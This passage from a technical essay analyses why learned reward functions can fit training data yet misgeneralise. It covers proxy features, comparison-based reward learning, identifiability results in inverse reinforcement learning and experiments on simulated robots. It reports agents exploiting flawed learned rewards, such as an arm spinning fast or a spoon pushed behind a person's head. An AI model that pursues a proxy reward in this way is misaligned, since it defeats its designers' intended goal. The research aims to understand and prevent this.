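Suppose the agent reaches the wall without the coin in k of n training episodes, and coin and wall agree in the rest. Take a goal that moves some weight t from the coin to the wall, giving weights (1 − t, t). Its reward is correct wherever the two features agree and wrong by t wherever they differ. The squared errors add up to kt², so the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is t√(k/n). If training accepts any goal with an error of at most δ, then

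t ≤ δ√(n/k)

The next table uses a tolerance of δ = 0.05, which is small beside a reward of 1.

| Share of episodes in which coin and wall differ | Largest weight that can move to the wall |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 |
| 4% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 0.25% | 1.00 |

If the coin and the wall are in different places in 1% of training episodes, half the weight can move from the coin to the wall. When the two are apart in deployment, an agent with weights (0.5, 0.5) values them equally, and a slightly larger tolerance would let it prefer the wall. The goal's error in such levels is 0.5, ten times the error allowed in training.

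Longer training on the same kind of data doesn't change these figures unless it also reduces the tolerated error, because the bound depends on the share k/n and not on the number of episodes. Experimenters can raise that share by moving the coin in some training levels, which does help. When the rewards contain random noise, the number of differing episodes matters rather than their share. If each reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the learner chooses weights that minimise the squared error, its estimate of the wall's weight is typically off by 0.5/√k, which is 0.05 with 100 differing episodes and 0.005 with 10,000.

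Several near ties can move more weight off the coin than one can. Suppose q proxies each differ from the coin in 1% of episodes, and no two of them differ in the same episode. Spreading the moved weight equally among them keeps each error small, and the total that can move rises to δ√(qn/k). With four such proxies and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 1.0, so the coin can lose all its weight. None of the four is redundant, and under exact rewards all of them would get weight zero. In this setting, adding predictive features enlarges the range of goals consistent with the training data, though the movable weight grows only with the square root of their number.

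### Why comparisons and labels let every feature in

An exact reward gives the learner an equation. A comparison gives it only an inequality: if situation a is better than situation b, the weights must give a the higher total. Suppose the old weights satisfy every comparison in the training data, with the closest pair differing by a margin M. A new feature has values between −B and B. Giving it weight v changes the difference between any two situations by at most 2B|v|, so every comparison still comes out right as long as

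|v| < M / (2B)

With a margin of 0.5 and a feature that runs from −1 to 1, any weight between −0.25 and 0.25 still fits the training data. The feature need not be redundant or even predictive, so a random number attached to each situation would work too. The same holds for class labels that count a situation as "wanted" if its total exceeds a threshold, except that the limit is M/B because each label involves only one total. Therefore, if the old features could fit a finite set of strict comparisons or labels, any new feature that isn't zero everywhere adds goals that also fit it.

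The surviving weight need not be small. Suppose a judge ranks an episode with both coin and wall above one with only the wall, and also above one with neither. These comparisons require w_c > 0 and w_c + w_w > 0, which the weights (1, 5) satisfy. Ranking the coin alone above the wall alone adds w_c > w_w, which excludes (1, 5) but not (1, 0.9). An agent with weights (1, 0.9) would take the coin if all else were equal. But if each step reduces reward by 0.01 and the coin is 20 steps further away than the wall, it would choose the wall, because 1 − 0.2 is less than 0.9. An agent with the intended weights would still fetch the coin. If the judge could also declare a tie between the wall alone and neither object, this would add the missing equation, w_w = 0.

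Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from someone's behaviour, also works with inequalities. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) use the fact that no alternative to an observed optimal choice was worth more. If rewards have a minimum and a maximum, those that fit the behaviour form a solid region with flat faces. The region always includes a reward of 0 everywhere, because that makes every choice optimal. Behaviour also cannot distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which differ only in scale and starting point. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities superficial and separate them from ambiguity that arises because one environment happens not to test a difference. They show that an experimenter who can freely choose environments needs only a small number to remove this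 second kind of ambiguity.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that if a judge's mistakes follow a known pattern, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in total reward. Comparisons can then be turned back into equations, and the rank argument applies to a table of feature differences between pairs. But the learner has to estimate the probabilities from a finite record of choices. If the wall's true weight is 0, the judge should choose "wall alone" over "nothing" 50% of the time, and if the weight is 0.1, about 52.5% of the time. The learner needs about 1,600 repetitions of that one comparison to separate the two rates by two standard errors.

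A judge who never errs reveals only the order of outcomes, which may not be enough to determine the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss of 10. A perfect judge of finished episodes ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 5 or 20. But the risky action is worth −2.5 on average in the first case and +5 in the second, so the safe action is better in the first and the risky one in the second. Asking the judge to compare gambles instead of finished episodes would show which action is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of preferences between gambles determines the reward except for its scale, certain shifts of reward between steps, and the value of transitions that can never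 occur.

### How often do the fitting rules disagree?

An extra dimension matters only if the goals in it give different answers in new situations. Thomas Cover calculated how often this happens for rules that assign one of two labels by the sign of a weighted sum. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), he calls a new point ambiguous if two rules that fit the training labels would label it differently.

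His result depends on a count. Of the 2^N ways to label N training points, a rule with d weights can produce

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{j=0}^{d−1} binom(N − 1, j)

where binom(N − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from N − 1. Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Picture each rule as a flat boundary between the positive and the negative points, and add a new point. If some boundary that separates the training points correctly also passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the new point on either side, so both labels remain possible. If no such boundary exists, the new point's label is already fixed. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, which leaves a rule with d − 1 weights, and such a rule can produce C(N, d − 1) labellings. These are exactly the labellings that leave the new point ambiguous. If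 all the labellings that the rule can produce are equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is

C(N, d − 1) / C(N, d)

With ten training examples, the figures are as follows.

| Weights | Labellings the rule can produce (of 1,024) | Labellings that leave the new point ambiguous | Probability of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92 | 20 | 22% |
| 5 | 512 | 260 | 51% |
| 9 | 1,022 | 1,004 | 98% |

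Cover's report gives the formula for boundaries with an offset, which need not pass through the origin. The offset is one more weight, so a rule with two features and an offset belongs in the first row.

When d is large, the probability that a new point is ambiguous depends mainly on α, the number of examples per weight. It stays close to 100% up to α = 2 and is approximately 1/(α − 1) beyond that, so it falls to 50% at three examples per weight and 10% at eleven. A designer who doubles the number of features therefore needs about twice as many examples to keep ambiguity at the same level. Cover also pointed out that ambiguity persists after fitting has become unlikely. At three examples per weight, a rule with many weights can fit almost no random labelling, but when it does fit one, about half of all new points remain ambiguous.

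These percentages assume random labels, whereas real categories tend to cluster. They also leave out the training algorithm, which may tend to put the boundary midway between the two groups and so label many ambiguous points correctly. *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2020) relaxes the first assumption by grouping points into sets that must share a label, as two photographs of one object should. For single random points, a rule with many weights can produce half of all labellings when there are two points per weight. For pairs of points with a similarity of 0.6 (where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), the paper's formula puts the halfway mark at about 1.26 pairs per weight. Because structure in the data changes the count, Cover's percentages don't carry over directly to images or game levels.

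Cover also assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Redundant features violate this assumption. If coin and wall agree throughout training, the learner can shift weight from one to the other without changing any training total, so it can give any total to a situation where they disagree. Such a situation is certain to be ambiguous, however many examples the learner has seen. Collecting more data lowers the ambiguity that Cover calculated, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity unless coin and wall disagree in some of the new data.

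### Identifying a reward from three known features

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which behaviour is enough to determine the reward. It assumes that the learner knows exactly how often an expert takes each action in each state, and that the expert takes better actions more often, according to a known formula, but sometimes takes the others. The frequencies then give equations for the reward, and rank is again the right test of whether those equations determine it.

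One expert's behaviour is never enough to identify the reward, because for any assignment of long-run values to the states, some reward function makes that behaviour optimal. With |S| states, the reward therefore has |S| free dimensions. A second expert with the same reward in a different environment adds |S| more unknown values, along with equations that link the two sets. The reward is then known up to an added constant exactly when the combined system of equations has rank 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. Two experts therefore identified a reward with 90 entries, one for each state and action, without restricting it to a short list of features.

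The reward was harder to identify in their model of a firm. The firm chooses how much to invest, and its state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, which makes 400 states. Productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, and Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward. In the two experts' environments, the rank was 552, but identification needed 799. The reward could therefore vary in 248 dimensions without changing either expert's behaviour, and only one of those dimensions is the harmless constant. Even so, every reward that fitted the two experts led to optimal behaviour in a third environment with much more volatile productivity.

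They then restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The unknowns are now the two sets of state values and d feature weights. If no weighted sum of the features is constant across all states and actions, the reward is exactly identifiable when

rank = 2|S| + d

for a table that holds the equations for both experts and the feature values. If some weighted sum is constant, a rank of 2|S| + d − 1 identifies the reward up to a constant. The firm's table had rank 803, which equals 2 · 400 + 3, so behaviour in the two environments fixed all three weights at their true values of 1, 1 and −1. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts a related condition in geometric terms: no weighted sum of the features, other than zero, may coincide with a change in reward that behaviour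 cannot reveal.

Rolland and colleagues conclude that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify, and the rank condition shows how much ambiguity each added feature creates. A reward with a separate entry for every state and action has 400 × 20 = 8,000 independent features. Suppose an analyst starts with the three known features and adds independent ones until there are 8,000, using the same two environments throughout. The ambiguity rises from 0 dimensions to 248, and each addition raises it by one dimension or not at all. So 248 of the 7,997 additions let in new rewards and the other 7,749 do not, regardless of the order in which the analyst adds them.

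Near ties affect this test too. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated environment, so a table can appear to pass only because its entries are slightly wrong. For the test without feature restrictions, they require σ, which measures how far the estimated table is from failing, to exceed a threshold that grows with the estimation error. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

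The exact result for the firm also depends on having the right three features. Rolland and colleagues built the simulated firm's reward from these features, so the restricted class was certain to contain it. An analyst of a real firm would have to justify the choice of features on other grounds, because full rank guarantees only that at most one reward in the class fits, not that the class contains the firm's true objective.

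## How can an added feature rule goals out?

A learner with few features may have only one goal that fits its training data, and that goal may be wrong. Adding a feature can help by letting the same data rule out a larger share of the goals the learner can express, or by supplying a distinction that the intended goal needs. It can also make new kinds of feedback possible, or leave a learner with limited capacity unable to express some of its old goals. Many of the goals it adds may never lead to different behaviour. Some of these effects remove goals from the consistent set, while others only change how its size should be interpreted.

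### The data refute a larger share

Suppose the training mazes contain red crosses, which earn a reward of 1, and red rings and blue rings, which earn 0. With shape as the only feature, there are 4 possible goals, and the data rule out all but "cross". With colour added, there are 16 possible goals, and the data rule out 14 of them. The two that remain, "cross" and "red and cross", differ only on blue crosses. The number of goals that fit the data has doubled, but their share of the possible goals has fallen from 1/4 to 1/8.

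In general, if k yes/no features produce m distinct combinations in training, 2^(2^k − m) of the 2^(2^k) possible goals fit. Their share is therefore

2^(2^k − m) / 2^(2^k) = 2^(−m)

In a richer representation with m′ distinct feature combinations in training, the share of goals consistent with the training data is 2^(−m′). Situations that differed on the old features still differ, and some that looked the same may now differ too, so m′ is at least m, the number of combinations under the old features. The share therefore never rises, and it halves with each combination the new feature adds to the training data.

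The share of goals in the class that fit the training data is the probability that a goal picked at random from the class would fit. When this share falls, a goal is less likely to fit by luck, so the data are a stricter test. But a stricter test doesn't necessarily make the intended goal easier to identify, as three ways of adding a feature to shape illustrate.

| Added feature | Fitting goals before and after | Share before and after |
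|---|---|---|
| Colour, when every cross is red and every ring blue | 1, then 4 | 1/4, then 1/4 |
| Colour, when some rings are red | 1, then 2 | 1/4, then 1/8 |
| Light or dark background, when both occur with each shape | 1, then 1 | 1/4, then 1/16 |

When colour always agrees with shape, adding it gives the training data no new combinations, so the share of goals refuted stays at 75% while three rivals to the intended goal appear. An unchanged share therefore doesn't rule out a perfect proxy. When some rings are red, the share rises to 87.5%, but the data no longer single out "cross" as they did with shape alone. Most of the newly refuted goals, such as "seek blue rings only", are ones the learner couldn't express before, so refuting them brings it no closer to the intended goal.

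*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) measured a similar share on real data. It was the share of models whose training error was within a fixed margin of the best model's, a group known as the Rashomon set. For decision trees seven levels deep, trained on a dataset of breast tumours, adding features made of random noise lowered the share. Adding copies of the most useful features raised it, although a copy contains no new information, because a larger share of the possible trees then used a good feature. The formula 2^(−m) counts each function once, however many trees express it, so adding a copy would leave the share given by the formula unchanged.

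The absolute size of the share of good models is also hard to interpret. A tree seven levels deep can have 128 endpoints, each predicting one of two classes, so the researchers treated even a share of about 10^−37% as large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves under certain assumptions that when trees are allowed to grow deeper, the number of poor trees increases exponentially faster than the number of good ones. The share can therefore fall simply because the class has gained many poor models.

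### When no goal fits without the feature

Suppose the designers want the agent to seek red crosses only. In training, red crosses earn 1, while blue crosses and blue rings earn 0. No goal based on shape alone fits, because some crosses earn 1 and others earn 0. With colour added, two goals fit, "red" and "red and cross". The consistent set grows from zero goals to two, but this is an improvement because the learner couldn't express the intended goal without colour.

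Designers can treat an empty set of goals as a sign that a feature is missing. *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (2016) uses the term "invalidation set" for correctly labelled examples that no rule over the current features can fit. Here, one red cross and one blue cross form such a set. This sign is reliable only if the labels are correct, because a mislabelled cross would produce the same conflict.

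When no goal fits the data exactly, many learning methods choose whatever fits best. Suppose the three kinds of object are equally common, and a learner accepts any goal whose error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best available. With shape alone, "cross" and "seek neither" are each wrong about one kind of object and the other two goals are wrong about two, so the learner accepts only the first pair. Adding colour lowers the best error rate from a third to zero, so the learner now accepts only "red" and "red and cross", and rejects both goals it accepted before, although the data haven't changed.

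The proof that the consistent set cannot shrink still holds, because it assumes a fixed standard of fit. Here, the standard depends on the best goal in the class, so it becomes stricter when the class gains a better goal. Semenova and colleagues (2019) define the Rashomon set by this moving standard, and call the version with a fixed limit on error the "anchored Rashomon set". Adding goals to the class can't remove any from the anchored set.

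A learner that assigns a probability to every goal can still become confident in one that doesn't fit the data. Suppose it sees only shape, starts with all four goals equally likely, and assumes that each reward has a 10% chance of being wrong. It then sees 13 red crosses with reward 1, and 10 blue crosses and 10 blue rings with reward 0. "Cross" fails to match 10 of these rewards, and "seek neither" fails to match 13. Each extra mismatch makes a goal one-ninth as likely, so "cross" ends up 729 times as likely as "seek neither". The learner is more than 99.8% confident in "cross", which is wrong about every blue cross.

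*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) identifies this problem in robots that learn from people. Even methods that track uncertainty only estimate which of the available goals is correct, without checking whether any of them is. Combining features more flexibly doesn't solve the problem either. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the chosen features limit which rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines them in a weighted sum or a neural network.

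### When the richer class loses old goals

The proof also assumes that the learner can still express every old goal after gaining a feature, which may not be true if its capacity is limited. Suppose a goal is a list of features that an object must have, and the learner has 16 bits to store the list. With 16 features to choose from, naming one takes 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16, so a goal can combine up to four. With 256 features, naming one takes 8 bits, so a goal can combine only two. The learner can then no longer express an intended goal that needs three features, such as "large red cross".

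The class of goals has still grown, from 2,516 (the ways to choose one to four of 16 features) to 32,896 (the ways to choose one or two of 256). Suppose large red crosses earn 1, while small red crosses, large blue crosses and large red rings earn 0. Suppose also that each of the other 13 original features is missing from at least one rewarded object, so no goal that requires it can fit. With 16 features, the only goal consistent with these data is "large red cross".

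If each of the 240 new features is also missing from some rewarded object, no goal fits in the richer representation. The consistent set shrinks from one goal to none, even though the learner still has every old feature and the data are unchanged. But if one new feature is a perfect proxy, present in every rewarded object and in no other, the set grows from one goal to four and does not include the intended goal. The four goals are the proxy alone and the proxy paired with size, colour or shape.

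The result depends on how the learner names features. If it uses one extra bit to mark each feature as old or new, an old feature takes 5 bits. "Large red cross" then takes 15 bits and remains available, but combinations of four old features do not. If the learner limits the number of features in a goal rather than the number of bits, the new class of goals still contains the old one, because any four of the original 16 features are also among the 256. If the learner only favours shorter descriptions, it can still express the old goals, and description length acts as a prior.

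This model is deliberately simple, and real neural networks don't store goals as lists of names. But they learn their own representations, so retraining can make them lose features too. A network with room for only two features might replace shape with colour if colour is easier to detect in the new data, and it could then no longer express "cross".

### Features that make finer feedback possible

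An added feature can also make new training data possible. A designer can tell an agent that colour doesn't matter, but the instruction is meaningful only if the agent can represent colour. In the original red-cross mazes, this instruction rules out three of the four fitting goals and leaves only "cross".

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues developed a way for people to teach a robot arm new features. For example, someone who doesn't want coffee spilled on a laptop may want the robot to carry a cup around it. From one demonstration, the robot might instead infer that the person likes curved paths or wants the cup kept upright. To teach it about horizontal distance, the person holds the arm above the laptop, then moves it away. The robot treats the positions along this movement as ordered from most to least "close to the laptop". Ten positions from one movement give 45 pairwise comparisons.

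These comparisons help the robot learn the feature itself, and further demonstrations or corrections then show how much the person cares about it. The improvement comes from the additional information as well as the richer representation. In the mazes, a designer could get the same result as the instruction about colour by adding a blue cross with reward 1 and a red ring with reward 0. A fair test of the feature would therefore compare adding it with spending the same effort on other training data.

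### Goals that never differ in deployment

Even when a feature adds many goals that fit the training data, agents that pursue them may all behave the same way. Let D be the set of deployment situations. Two goals have the same deployment behaviour if they lead to the same choices in every situation in D. Let B be the number of distinct deployment behaviours, so that goals with the same behaviour are counted once.

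Suppose the agent meets objects one at a time and fetches those that its goal marks as wanted. If u feature combinations appear in deployment but not in training, the fitting goals can mark each of them as wanted or unwanted, so

B = 2^u

With five features that always agree in training, over a billion goals fit the training data. If deployment contains only one new combination of features, those goals produce two behaviours, fetching that object or leaving it. With ten new combinations there are 1,024 behaviours, and with none there is only one. If the classes of goals are nested, adding a feature can't reduce the number of behaviours, because every old goal has a counterpart that behaves identically. But if the feature reveals no new combinations in deployment, it doesn't increase the number of behaviours either, however many goals it adds.

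Similar duplication occurs among models trained on real data. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) listed all the near-best trees for several datasets, then grouped those that made identical predictions for every possible input. For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people released from prison will be arrested again, they found about 12,800 trees but only about 2,100 distinct sets of predictions. For a dataset about accepting shopping coupons, they found 666 trees and 55 distinct sets. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) warn that a more complex rule can usually be written as a larger number of trees, so counting trees gives complex rules extra weight.

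Two equivalent decision trees can behave differently if some information is missing. Suppose a rule predicts "yes" only when two conditions hold. One tree starts by checking the first condition, and another starts with the second. If the first condition is unknown and the second is false, the answer must be "no". The tree that starts with the second condition gives that answer, but the other can't complete its first check. The trees count as one behaviour only if both features are always available in deployment.

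The same issue arises with numerical rewards. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an agent whose own reward is added to a separate reward for each task. It proves that two candidates for the agent's own reward lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. Doubling the agent's own reward can therefore change its optimal behaviour, although Amin and Singh treat a change of scale as harmless when there is no separate task reward. For example, agents that value a cross at 1 and at 2 will both fetch it if the journey carries no penalty, but only the second will if the penalty is 1.5.

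A small change in the environment can also separate goals that produced identical behavior in training. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A goal that gives the action a reward of 1 either way has the same average reward as one that gives 1,001 for A and −999 for B. If the probability of A falls from 50% to 49.9%, the average reward under the second goal falls from 1 to −1, so an agent with that goal might stop taking the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that such ambiguity can prevent reliable transfer to a new environment even when the change is arbitrarily small. Rewards that depend only on the state and action, not the outcome, avoid this problem, but restricting rewards this way is safe only if the true reward has the same form.

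### Which measure answers which question?

In the mazes with red crosses, red rings and blue rings, adding colour affects the three measures differently.

| Measure | Shape alone | Shape and colour | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 1 | 2 | How many goals do the data leave open? |
| Share | 1/4 | 1/8 | How likely is a random goal from the class to fit? |
| Distinct behaviours, with blue crosses in deployment | 1 | 2 | How many ways of acting in deployment remain possible? |
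| Distinct behaviours, without blue crosses in deployment | 1 | 1 | How many ways of acting in deployment remain possible? |

The number of distinct behaviours is the most relevant measure for a designer worried about what the agent will do, but counting them requires knowing which situations will occur. If the designer wrongly assumes that there will be no blue crosses, the goals "cross" and "red and cross" look interchangeable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore measures differences in the features that models rely on separately from differences in their predictions. Because finding every near-best neural network is generally infeasible, it counts only those that particular training procedures produce, so the count depends on the training method as well as on the data and the features.

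## What happened in experiments that added, removed or separated features?

Experiments with simulated robots and video games show that an added feature can make learned behaviour much worse or much better. A simulated arm reached its target less reliably the more irrelevant features its reward model received, while a feeding robot spilled the food when its reward model had no information about the food. Researchers have also improved behaviour without changing the list of features, either by specifying which ones matter or by adding training situations in which the features do not vary together. These experiments measured what agents did after a particular training method had produced one goal. None counted the goals that fit the training data, so the results do not show whether that set grew or shrank.

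### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found effects in both directions using a single method across three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

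A program compared pairs of recorded attempts and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better. A neural network, the reward model, learned from these labels alone to give each step a reward so that the better attempt in each pair had the higher total. An agent then trained for a million steps to maximise this learned reward, and the researchers scored its behaviour with the true reward.

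The good and bad attempts came from an agent already trained on the true reward, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. Comparing every pair within sets of 40, 120 and 324 attempts gave datasets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The table shows the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three training runs. Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 new comparisons that the reward model got right.

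| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Weak reinforcement learning can't explain the low success rates. In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the agent trained on the true reward. In Reacher, it earned a learned reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the other agent, but its true reward was far lower (−42.7 compared with −5.6).

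High test accuracy shows only that the reward model is right about attempts like those in the training data. The agent searches for whatever behaviour earns the most learned reward, which can lead it into situations that no comparison covered. The learned goal therefore partly determines which situations arise in deployment, and the agent's search tends to find those where the goal is wrong.

### Irrelevant features and a spinning arm

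The Reacher reward model received 13 numbers about each step. The true reward depended on five of them: the gap between the arm's tip and the target, and the turning force at each joint. The other eight described the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the target. When Tien and colleagues removed these eight, the arm's behaviour improved drastically. With 7,140 comparisons, performance worsened almost linearly as they left more of the eight in.

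With all the features present, the arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, steps with high joint speeds had slightly higher rewards, so the reward model had learned to reward speed a little. This had little effect on how it scored the recorded attempts, but the agent could earn a large reward by spinning much faster than the arm had in any of them.

The limit derived earlier for comparisons, v < M/(2B), shows how such a small weight can do so much damage. Suppose the closest pair of attempts differs by a margin M of 0.5, and speed stays between −1 and 1 in training, so B is 1. The limit is then 0.25, so a weight of 0.2 on speed fits every comparison. If the agent later reaches a speed of 50, that weight adds 10 to its total, which is 20 times the margin. This can happen even if speed isn't redundant.

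The irrelevant features did more harm when the judge made mistakes. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who sometimes chose the worse of two attempts, mostly when they were close in quality. They estimated how far the agent's situations had moved from those in the training data, using a measure that is higher when the two are easier to tell apart. In Feeding, the judge's mistakes raised this measure from 4.7 to 13.2 with the irrelevant features, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

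Skalse and colleagues' result that a judge's mistakes can be informative assumes unlimited data and a known pattern of mistakes. In these experiments, mistakes generally led to worse behaviour, and test accuracy did not predict this. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

Reward learning had fewer problems in HalfCheetah, a simpler task in which a simulated running robot earns reward essentially for its forward speed. The reward model received that speed directly as a feature. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the worse of two agents. With 7,140, it was about the same for both, and with 52,326, it was much higher for the better one.

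De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine had already reported in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that extra information could harm imitation, in which a learner copies an expert's actions instead of inferring a reward. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light, so it may learn to brake only when the light is already on. When the network drives the car, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may fail to stop for a pedestrian. If the designers cover the dashboard, the network has to use the view of the road.

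In the recordings, "brake when the dashboard light is on" and "brake when something is in the way" fit almost equally well. If the dashboard is covered, the network can't express the first rule. Tien and colleagues cite later work that traces the harm in imitation to noise in the expert's actions that is correlated over time. Their own reward models had a different problem. Joint speed was a weak clue to the reward, and it became harmful only when the agent pushed it beyond its usual range.

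### A wrong goal built from a relevant feature

Removing the irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, because the main error involved a feature that the true reward needs. The reward model received the spoon's position relative to the mouth, including whether it was in front or behind. In most recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front. The model learned that moving backwards towards the mouth was good, but not that the spoon should stop there, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

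A one-dimensional version shows the error. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The intended goal is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the learned goal is closer to −d.

| Position of the spoon | d | Intended goal, −\|d\| | Learned goal, −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | −10 | 10 |

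The two goals use the same feature and agree wherever the spoon is in front of the mouth, so removing every irrelevant feature would not rule out either one. Replacing d with plain distance would exclude the wrong goal in this simplified case, but only because the learner could no longer tell front from back. Adding attempts with the spoon behind the head would also exclude it, and the learner could still tell front from back.

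Researchers can collect such attempts from the agent as it learns, since an agent with the wrong goal will produce them. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 attempts from the latest agent, compared them with one another and with earlier attempts, and continued training on the enlarged dataset. The reward model still made few errors on test comparisons, and the agent's behaviour remained poor. They tested only one schedule, with short bursts of retraining, so other ways of collecting new comparisons might work better.

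### A missing feature and a ready-made one

Tien and colleagues also ran Feeding without giving the reward model information about the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The 97.3% and the 60.3% reported above come from separate sets of runs, so the 4.0% is best compared with the 97.3%.

An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited view, so the remaining features were enough for feeding the person. They weren't enough for learning that the food mattered from comparisons, because the reward model couldn't represent the intended goal without information about the food.

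This failure was visible before the agent started training. On the situations used to train the reward model, the distance between the learned and true rewards (0 means they are equivalent) was 0.165 with full information and 0.684 without information about the food. The same measurement did not reveal the harm from a judge's mistakes, because the reward learned from a judge who made mistakes was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from a perfect judge (0.136 against 0.165). It was further from the true reward only in situations that agents reached later (0.164 against 0.130).

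In Itch Scratching, adding a feature helped. A successful scratch must touch the right spot, far enough from the previous point of contact and without too much force. The reward model received the tool's current and previous positions, the position of the spot and the forces. These inputs together determine whether a scratch has occurred, but the model failed to learn the task from them, even after the researchers enlarged the dataset and the network, removed the irrelevant features and used a judge who made no mistakes.

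Adding a yes/no feature, "scratched", that showed whether the robot had completed the scratching motion sharply improved performance. A measure of how far the agent had moved from its training situations fell from 15.6 to 8.6.

The new feature added no information, because the other features determine its value in every situation, including outside training. It therefore reveals no new feature combinations and can't add to the behaviors that fit the data. It helped by making the intended goal easier for the network to learn, which depends on the learner's prior. Tien and colleagues suspect that, without the feature, the network settled on simple patterns that involved a few variables and held throughout an attempt. The rule for a scratch combines many variables, each of which matters only at certain moments.

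### Telling the learner which features matter

Designers can remove irrelevant features only if they know which ones are irrelevant, and these may differ between users. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify them from instructions. In its task, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The robot's representation has 19 numbers: three for its gripper's position, nine for the gripper's orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A user demonstrates a movement and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The language model then marks each number as relevant or irrelevant.

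The simplest way to use these marks is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, which removes the features. Masked IRL keeps them and adds a penalty to training instead. It adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the learned reward changes:

penalty = Σ |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

Here s is a situation, r is the learned reward for the given instruction, and the sum covers every irrelevant number j in every demonstrated situation. A goal that ignores the irrelevant numbers has a penalty of zero.

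The noise also creates situations that no demonstration contained. If the laptop stood beside the person in every demonstration, "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the person" would fit about equally well. Moving only the person changes the reward under "avoid the person" but not under "avoid the laptop", so the penalty favours "avoid the laptop". The learner keeps its full representation and uses the instruction to distinguish goals that the demonstrations left ambiguous.

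The researchers simulated users who liked, disliked or ignored each of five properties, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, leaving out the user who ignores everything. They tested how often the learned reward gave the better of two new movements the higher score. They report results up to 15% better, with up to 4.7 times less data, than an earlier method that gives the reward model the instruction but no marks.

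Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero also beat the earlier method when the marks were correct, but it performed poorly when the language model supplied them, especially with more demonstrations. The penalty still worked with the language model's marks. Hwang and colleagues think the difference arises because a wrong mark deletes something the reward needs, much as in Feeding without the food. Their check of the marks doesn't settle this, because it covered only six simple preferences, and the language model kept every relevant number when the instructions for these were clear.

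They also tested the method on a real robot with 1,200 human demonstrations covering 50 preferences. For each preference, they used the learned reward to choose a movement and calculated its regret, the amount by which its true reward fell short of the best available. Compared with the earlier method, average regret was 59.4% lower with correct marks and 44.8% lower with the language model's marks.

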